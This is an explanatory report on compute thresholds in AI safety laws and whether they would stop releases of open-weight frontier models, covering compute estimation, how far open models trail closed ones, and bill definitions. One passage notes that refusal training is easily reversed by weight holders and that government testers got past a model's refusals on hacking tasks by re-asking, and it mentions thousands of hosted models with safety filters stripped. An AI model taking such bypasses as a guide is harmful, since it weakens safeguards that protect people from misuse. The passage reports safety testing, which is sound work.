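# Whether compute thresholds in AI safety laws will stop the release of open-weight frontier models

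## Open-weight models, base models and compute thresholds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A compute threshold is the amount of computing power used in training above which a law applies to a model or its developer. The European Union and California already have laws with such a threshold, and several US federal AI safety bills drafted in 2026 include one. Critics of these bills argue that the threshold would cover large open-weight models, that the bills' requirements do not suit models their developers no longer control, and that developers would therefore stop releasing the weights of their most capable models. Those who want open models covered answer that these models most need scrutiny before release because they cannot be recalled.

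### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Given some text, the program uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. During training, the developer feeds in text, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

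The first and largest stage of training produces the base model, which continues text fluently but is poor at following instructions. In later stages, called post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems and teach it to decline harmful requests. These stages can change a model greatly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of K3, in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

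Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, and once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can do it with far less computation than the original training took. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law review article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites estimates that improvements made after training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. So the model a developer tests and publishes may be much weaker than the versions in circulation a few months later.

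A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn. It could do this because Anthropic had never published their weights. An order like that could not remove the copies of a published model. Hedlin (2026), an advocate of open release, describes this as the lack of a "kill switch" in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

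Safeguards inside the model do not close this gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

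The same institute acknowledges the benefits of open models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and nobody else can change or retire that copy. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Open models can also be cheaper to use. One long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, compared with an estimated $46 with the Chinese GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

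### Why lawmakers count compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Several American proposals set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

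One reason to regulate by compute rather than by dangerous abilities is that a developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance, from the size of the model and the amount of data, and so know before starting whether the law will apply. Abilities can be tested only once there is a model to test, and the results are hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no standard method exists, that small changes in the wording of a question can shift the score, and that proving a model lacks an ability is much harder than finding one it has. If a dangerous ability is discovered only after release, it is too late to withdraw an open model, which makes the case for a trigger that works in advance stronger for open models than for closed ones. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some requirements, since other people can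 train them further and no one can rescind them.

Compute is also something an outsider could check. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a regulator could calculate total compute from those hours. So far such checks are mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all existing rules rely on figures reported by the developers themselves.

Training compute is linked to ability, but only loosely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests), it used older models to fit a curve showing roughly the best score reached with a given amount of compute in the first training stage, then checked the curve against newer models. On four of the six, the share of newer models that fell under the curve was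 within 2% of the share expected. In mathematics, the curve kept rising, as models achieved higher scores with the same compute every year.

A curve of that kind shows an upper limit, and a particular model can be far below it. The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of models with their estimated compute and a combined capability score. Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI released in July 2025, is listed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP with a score of 147. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, but even if it were wrong by a factor of five, the two models would be on opposite sides of the European threshold.

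Legislators are probably most persuaded by the argument that a high compute threshold exempts university groups and small firms, which do not spend what frontier models cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and researchers have estimated the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $70 million to $290 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold burdens very few developers.

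But a fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, which is the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 in the American proposals. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 by the time they wrote. Some drafters therefore add a cost or revenue test, or let a regulator change the threshold.

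Supporters of thresholds concede most of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, partly because it leaves out how a model spreads through the economy, and accepts it at most as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion because the thresholds leave out the compute a model uses when it runs, and more of that compute can also improve its abilities. Compute is therefore defensible as a filter, but whether it harms open release depends on what the law requires of the models above the threshold.

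### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Besides Moonshot, the leading Chinese developers are Z.ai with its GLM series, DeepSeek, and Alibaba with Qwen. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Among American companies, Amazon released Ergo on December 1 (Amazon, 2026), and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish weights.

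*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar earlier estimates, with an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

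Three months is a low estimate of how far open models lag, though. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones, which developers cannot train for. Amazon's own results show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Amazon's new model, Ergo, scored 74.2, about level with Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Kimi 13.1, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. The private result deserves some trust because Amazon had no motive to choose a test on which its new model loses so badly to a rival's.

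In July, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. It put the lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, but its method differs from AISI's, so the two estimates are not good evidence of a trend. AISI had also warned that it could not tell from its result whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. AISI sees the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

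Whichever estimate is right, open models lag closed ones by only months. They will soon have the abilities of any closed model lawmakers have in mind today, even if they take less compute to train.

### What counts as a withdrawal

When people say that a law will make developers withdraw open models, they may mean any of five things.

The plainest is no release at all. The developer trains the model, perhaps sells access to it, and never publishes the weights.

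Delaying a release matters much less than stopping it. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It again released the weights after the launch with K3.1 Pro, this time 12 days later. A law that requires tests or a notice period before publication could lengthen such a wait without preventing the release.

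A developer may also release the weights of only a smaller model. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and two days later launched GPT-5 as a closed product, with about 13 times the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Alibaba released the weights of a mid-sized Qwen3 model that summer and kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed. In both pairs the open model falls below 10^25 FLOP and the closed one above it. The law may have influenced these choices, but the same pattern would appear if the companies were simply selling their best models and giving away lesser ones.

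A developer can exclude some countries by publishing a model's weights but refusing a licence to people there or blocking their downloads. Copies can still cross the border, though a company that respects the licence will not use them.

Models are removed from download sites only after publication, usually by the sites themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) found, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that in 2026 Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised that their safety filters had been stripped out. Taking down a page does not remove the copies people have already made.

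In the strict sense, a withdrawal from release happens when a developer that would have published a model's weights does not, because of the law. Both halves are necessary. GPT-5 does not qualify without evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have published it. A delay qualifies only if it never ends, and the release of a smaller model only if the law is what kept the larger one back. Exclusion of a country and removal from a site fall outside, since in both cases the weights are already public. This is a narrow definition, and a law could do open development real harm, through long delays for instance, without causing a single withdrawal. It does have the advantage that one can say what would have to happen. Four conditions must all hold:

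1. A law with a compute threshold is in force and binds the developer.
2. The law's coverage definition takes in the model that the developer wants to publish.
3. The law imposes at least one duty that the developer cannot meet while the weights are open.
4. The developer responds by withholding the weights.

The probability of a withdrawal is the product of the probabilities of the four conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. If each had an even chance, the result would be about 6%. This figure is only an illustration, but it shows that the conditions may be unlikely to hold together even when each is plausible. Proving that a published base model exceeds a bill's threshold establishes only part of the second condition. The duties the bill imposes also matter. A duty to publish a safety plan is no harder to meet with open weights than with closed ones, but a duty to be able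 to shut down every copy would be impossible to meet with open weights.

The fourth condition concerns business more than law. A developer that cannot comply might train a smaller model, exclude a country from the release, or publish anyway and risk the penalty. A developer without enough computing capacity to meet demand also gives up a good deal by withholding its weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had far exceeded its capacity. As Krywko points out, releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so K3 can spread well beyond what Moonshot could serve itself.

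## Working out whether a model's training compute crosses the line

Two numbers are usually enough for a rough estimate of a language model's training compute. One is the number of parameters, or weights. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the developer feeds in. Multiply the two, then multiply by six:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

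The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the hardware multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU's 10^25 threshold, give this formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

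Most leading open-weight models use a different design, called a mixture of experts. Much of the model consists of small sub-networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. The parameters a token skips require no arithmetic, so the formula should include only the active ones. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active for each token. Using the total in the formula would overstate K3's compute by a factor of about 27.

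The example model from here on has 50 billion active parameters and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a little above the European threshold and about an eighth of the 10^26 in the American proposals.

This covers only pretraining. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. If reinforcement learning uses half as much compute as pretraining, the example model's total rises to 1.8 × 10^25. Later stages add a lot in practice too. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens, which gives pretraining compute of 3.0 × 10^24. Moonshot trained that model further to make Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5, whose totals Epoch AI estimates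 at 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24.

One can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a small model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do 989 trillion operations a second. At half of top speed, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

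The share of top speed is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Suppose the example model's pretraining took 8.4 million H100-hours at 40%. An outsider who knew the hours but not the percentage could estimate anywhere from 0.9 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations, a range that spans the European threshold.

The European Commission accepts both methods, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the example model's pretraining, that margin gives a range of 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25, so the true figure could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. With reinforcement learning included, even the bottom of the range is above the threshold.

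### What goes into the total

The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, which covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment. It names pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). The European Commission says no complete list is possible, and its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In an annex, it also decides particular cases, and some of these decisions can move a model across the threshold.

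The compute used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data is publicly accessible, and this includes samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction. So if a larger model with 250 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens for the example model, and the developer keeps one trillion, this adds 0.5 × 10^25 operations. A rule that counted only the kept tokens would add a tenth of that. Developers can reasonably object that they seldom use a whole generated dataset and cannot easily trace the compute behind the part they do use. Counting everything removes the need to trace it but includes compute spent on data they never trained on. The exemption for public data also has an odd result, since a developer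 that published its synthetic dataset could apparently exclude the compute used to generate it.

Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute the teacher uses to write private training text. Without this exclusion, a tiny model distilled from a giant one would have all of the giant model's training compute added to its own. But the distilled model gets much of its ability from the teacher. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, does cover models distilled from a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute to train. California's law does not address distillation.

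To make Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes. On a plain reading of the European rules, the extra training of the teachers does not count towards the final model's compute, even though its purpose was to improve that model. If the example model's developer did all its reinforcement learning this way, the model's total could fall from 1.8 × 10^25 towards 1.2 × 10^25. However, the general rule about counting everything that contributes supports including the teachers' training, so a developer near the threshold would want a lawyer's opinion.

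The EU does not count failed experiments or exploratory research toward a model's training compute, reasoning that only the researchers learn from them. Epoch AI compared what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research computing with the cost of their final training runs, and found that the final runs were a minority of the total. A law that counted all of this computing would therefore more than double the training compute attributed to a typical model.

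Chips work faster when they use shorter, less exact numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts them all equally, though one could argue that a less exact operation should count for less. The number format doesn't affect the token formula, but an outsider who estimates compute from the chips may have to guess it, and a wrong guess can halve or double the answer. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, it assumed 16-bit because the developer had not said which format it used.

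Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. The EU requires them to add up the compute used to train all the merged models. Two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the threshold, but their merger is above it at 1.2 × 10^25, although merging itself takes almost no computation. The annex does not specify how to count compute when both models were built from the same earlier model, but counting that model's compute once seems the natural reading.

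When one company fine-tunes another's model, whose compute counts depends on how each law defines its coverage. In the EU, the fine-tuning company generally takes on a developer's duties only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### When developers publish no figures

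Publishing a model's weights reveals its size but not how many tokens it was trained on or how much reinforcement learning followed. Before the weights are released, even the size can be a guess. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters. The true number was more than twice that, so a compute estimate based on that figure would have been less than half the correct one.

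When there is too little information for either method, researchers can estimate compute from test scores. Epoch AI took models whose compute is known, fitted a curve of score against compute for each test, and used the curves to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. It checked the method by leaving models with known compute out of the fit and estimating their compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but the model's actual compute was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below it.

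Epoch does not use this method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation may also raise their scores. Many of the strongest open models now work this way, so the method fails for the models where it would be most useful.

Estimates based on a company's statements about cost are even less precise. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used that to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. That range covers almost exactly the gap between the European and American thresholds. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models, open and closed, that were probably above 10^25. It thought another 22 were below that level but could not rule out that they were above it.

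### Open-weight models above and below the thresholds

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, is a clear early example of an open model above 10^25. It is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters count, and with 15.6 trillion training tokens the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, the figure listed in *Compute-intensive models*. The leading open models of 2025 were mostly mixtures of experts and used far less compute. The five listed below from Epoch AI's table, dated July 2025 to January 2026, all fall between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24.

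One exception is Grok 2.5, an older model whose weights xAI published in August 2025 (Jiang, *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Grok-2, the model family Grok 2.5 belongs to, at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Published estimates don't cover newer models. Epoch AI's May 2026 table, for example, has no compute figures for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6. The token count for Kimi K3 is missing, but we can use the formula to calculate how many tokens would take it over each threshold. With 104.2 billion active parameters, K3 would pass 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at 160 trillion.

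Sixteen trillion tokens is barely more than Kimi K2 was trained on. If Moonshot kept K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, K3 was trained on about 50 trillion tokens and took 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Moonshot used 36 trillion, as the developers of two small models in the European Commission's annex did, K3 took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if it used no more data than for K2, pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modest amount of later training would bring the total above the threshold. So K3 very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP.

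Training Moonshot's model is very unlikely to have taken more than 10^26 operations. That would require about 70 million H100-hours, or 20,000 H100s running for almost five months, and Moonshot is short of chips, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, whose author had met some of the team in China.

Single figures in the table below are Epoch AI's estimates, with any confidence labels it gives. The entries for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two Kimi K3 models come from the formula.

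| Open-weight model | Weights published | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 (likely) | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 (confident) | No | No |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 (estimate for Grok-2) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 (likely) | No | No |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 (likely) | No | No |
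| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 (likely) | Probably not | No |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | No estimate | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | No estimate | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 10^25 if trained on 34 trillion tokens | Uncertain | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About 1–3 × 10^25 | Very probably | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | As K3, plus further post-training | Very probably | Very unlikely |

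DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, which makes it close in size to the example model, and it would pass 10^25 at a token count within the range that developers now use. Alibaba has announced an open-weight Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Interconnects, but that figure is the total, and the formula uses only active parameters.

No model in the table is likely to be above 10^26. Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26, could change this soonest. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish the model's weights in about six months, and in February 2026 he answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether it would be made open, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page lists the weights as closed.

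### When open models will pass 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its middle scenario that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. One check on whether that rate suits open models is to apply it to Kimi K2.5, which was released in January 2026 and trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, the best open models should have reached 10^25 FLOP around June 2026, and Kimi K3 appeared in July. The best open models would then reach 10^26 FLOP in December 2027.

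K3's training compute is uncertain, so the projected date for an open model to pass 10^26 FLOP ranges from about July 2027, if K3 took 2.3 × 10^25, to January 2028, if it only just reached 10^25. Growth could well be slower, because Chinese developers have trouble getting chips. If their compute only doubles each year, the range becomes autumn 2028 to late 2029. The end of 2027 seems a fair central guess, with more room for delay than for an early arrival.

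Training on more data could bring open models to the threshold sooner, but the ratio of data to parameters can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If Moonshot had followed that trend from K2 to K3, K3 would have needed about 156 trillion tokens, more than four times the largest token count in the European Commission's examples.

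All this concerns developers that are short of chips. A large American company can already train above 10^26, as xAI did with Grok 3 by February 2025, so the date depends on when it chooses to publish. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts include closed models but exclude new versions made by post-training an older model. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

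### Compute as a proxy for capability

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue that training compute is an indirect and increasingly unreliable measure of what a model can do. Better data, new designs and distillation all let developers build more capable models with fewer operations. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They conclude that a threshold will always cover some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. They also worry that it will push developers towards designs that need less compute, whether or not these are safer.

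Efficiency gains are large enough to matter within the life of a law. In a launch post quoted by Interconnects, Moonshot says K3 improved "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2, which came out a year earlier. If developers kept up that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match today's 10^26 FLOP models in two and a half years. This is Moonshot's figure for its own product, but Epoch AI's data point in the same direction. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126 on Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took less than a quarter of that compute and scores 141.

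Kimi K3 made this criticism popular. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports the view of Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind that Western policy and investment rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. Days before K3 launched, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

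But K3 is also the largest open model so far, which supports the other side. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that, after allowing for benchmark scores that overstate its ability, K3 performs about as well as expected for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its preliminary score on Epoch's index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Moonshot used its compute more efficiently, but it also trained a much bigger model, and nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the gain came from efficiency and how much from size.

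The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most appropriate one for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. To allow for mistakes, the AI Act lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission classify a model below it as posing one. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn themselves accept that a law needs a clear rule, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether it covered them. They do not propose a specific replacement for the threshold.

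The two sides are partly comparing different sets of models. Among models of the same year and similar design, the one trained with more compute is usually more capable, so a threshold can pick out the leaders for a while. Across several years, compute becomes a weaker guide to capability. Grok 3, for example, scores ten points lower on Epoch's index than Kimi K2.5, which took far less compute. If xAI published Grok 3 now, a law with a 10^26 threshold and no other test would cover it and leave out Kimi K3. Raising the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable, as Epoch suggests regulators may have to, would leave out still more of the strongest open models.

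## Deciding whether a bill's definition covers the base model

A coverage definition usually describes both the model, normally by its training compute, and the developer, often by its revenue or AI spending. For today's open-weight models, the compute threshold alone decides most cases. The two common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The example model, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between them, and Kimi K3 very probably does too, so only a law with the lower threshold would cover them.

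| Law or bill | Status | Compute line (FLOP) | Size test for the developer | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None | Above the line |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the fuller duties only | Below |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Below |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill in the US House | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, for the fuller duties only | Below |
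| California SB 27 | Introduced December 2026 | 10^25 | Over $1 billion a year on frontier research and development, for the research limits | Above |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 | Over $100 million of compute | Below |

SB 53 is the American law to read most closely, because later drafts borrow from it. Its definitions, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, describe a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations and a "frontier developer" as, roughly, whoever trained it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained in its September analysis of the bill that a company meeting only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report. A large frontier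 developer must also publish a safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act repeats many of these definitions almost word for word. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text they introduced in July, counts any entity that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

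The sponsors' discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a narrower definition that left out every developer with less than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A post on LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. Such a lab could have trained frontier models without having any duties under the bill. The July text closes the loophole for the basic duties, but both higher tiers still require revenue as well as spending. A well-funded lab with no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent. This could benefit an open-weight developer that relies on investors' money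 and gives its models away.

Two draft bills use the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One is SB 27, a California bill to slow AI research (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Its research limits apply to a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year, including compute and staff pay. The other is the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although its compute threshold is ten times lower. A bill can therefore cover more models and still require less of their developers.

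By early December there were three more federal drafts: the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan has revised without Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers these bills would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department but gives no compute threshold for any of them. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the bill's target only as frontier AI. Any of the three bills would probably miss every open-weight model published so far if its threshold were 10^26, but would very probably cover Kimi K3 if it were 10^25.

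Hashim and colleagues point out that none of these three drafts would override stronger state laws. A developer could then face both a federal threshold and a lower Californian one, and it would have to comply with at least the Californian law once it crossed the lower threshold. The June draft, by contrast, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

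### Who can move the line

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. Only California's legislature can change the threshold in SB 53, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the purpose as reaching the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd when the thresholds can only rise. If developers learn to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the sensible response is to lower the compute threshold. The best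 open-weight models have tended to reach a given level of ability later than closed ones and with less compute, so a threshold that can only rise will tend to miss them.

How soon the Under Secretary acted would matter too. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they will grow about 21-fold in two years. In the previous section's central projection, open models reach 10^26 FLOP around December 2027. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 FLOP before then, open models would not reach it until about the middle of 2029.

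### Base models and models still in the lab

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both treat a frontier model as a kind of foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A base model easily fits this description because it has been trained on trillions of tokens of general text and is used mainly as a starting point for other models. A model adapted from it for one narrow task fits less well. If a hospital group trains K3 to do nothing except summarise patient notes, it can argue that it did not design the result for generality, though the weights remain about as adaptable as before.

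Both definitions apply whether or not the model is released. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer once it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the compute test includes what the company has used or "intends to use". A base model is therefore covered from the start of the training run, even if it never leaves the company's servers.

The FRONTIER Act probably covers base models, even before release. It defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company might argue that a base model stored on a disk is neither, but that argument probably wouldn't get far, because companies train base models to build products from them and American courts read such phrases broadly. The SAFE AI Act leaves less doubt, since its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment.

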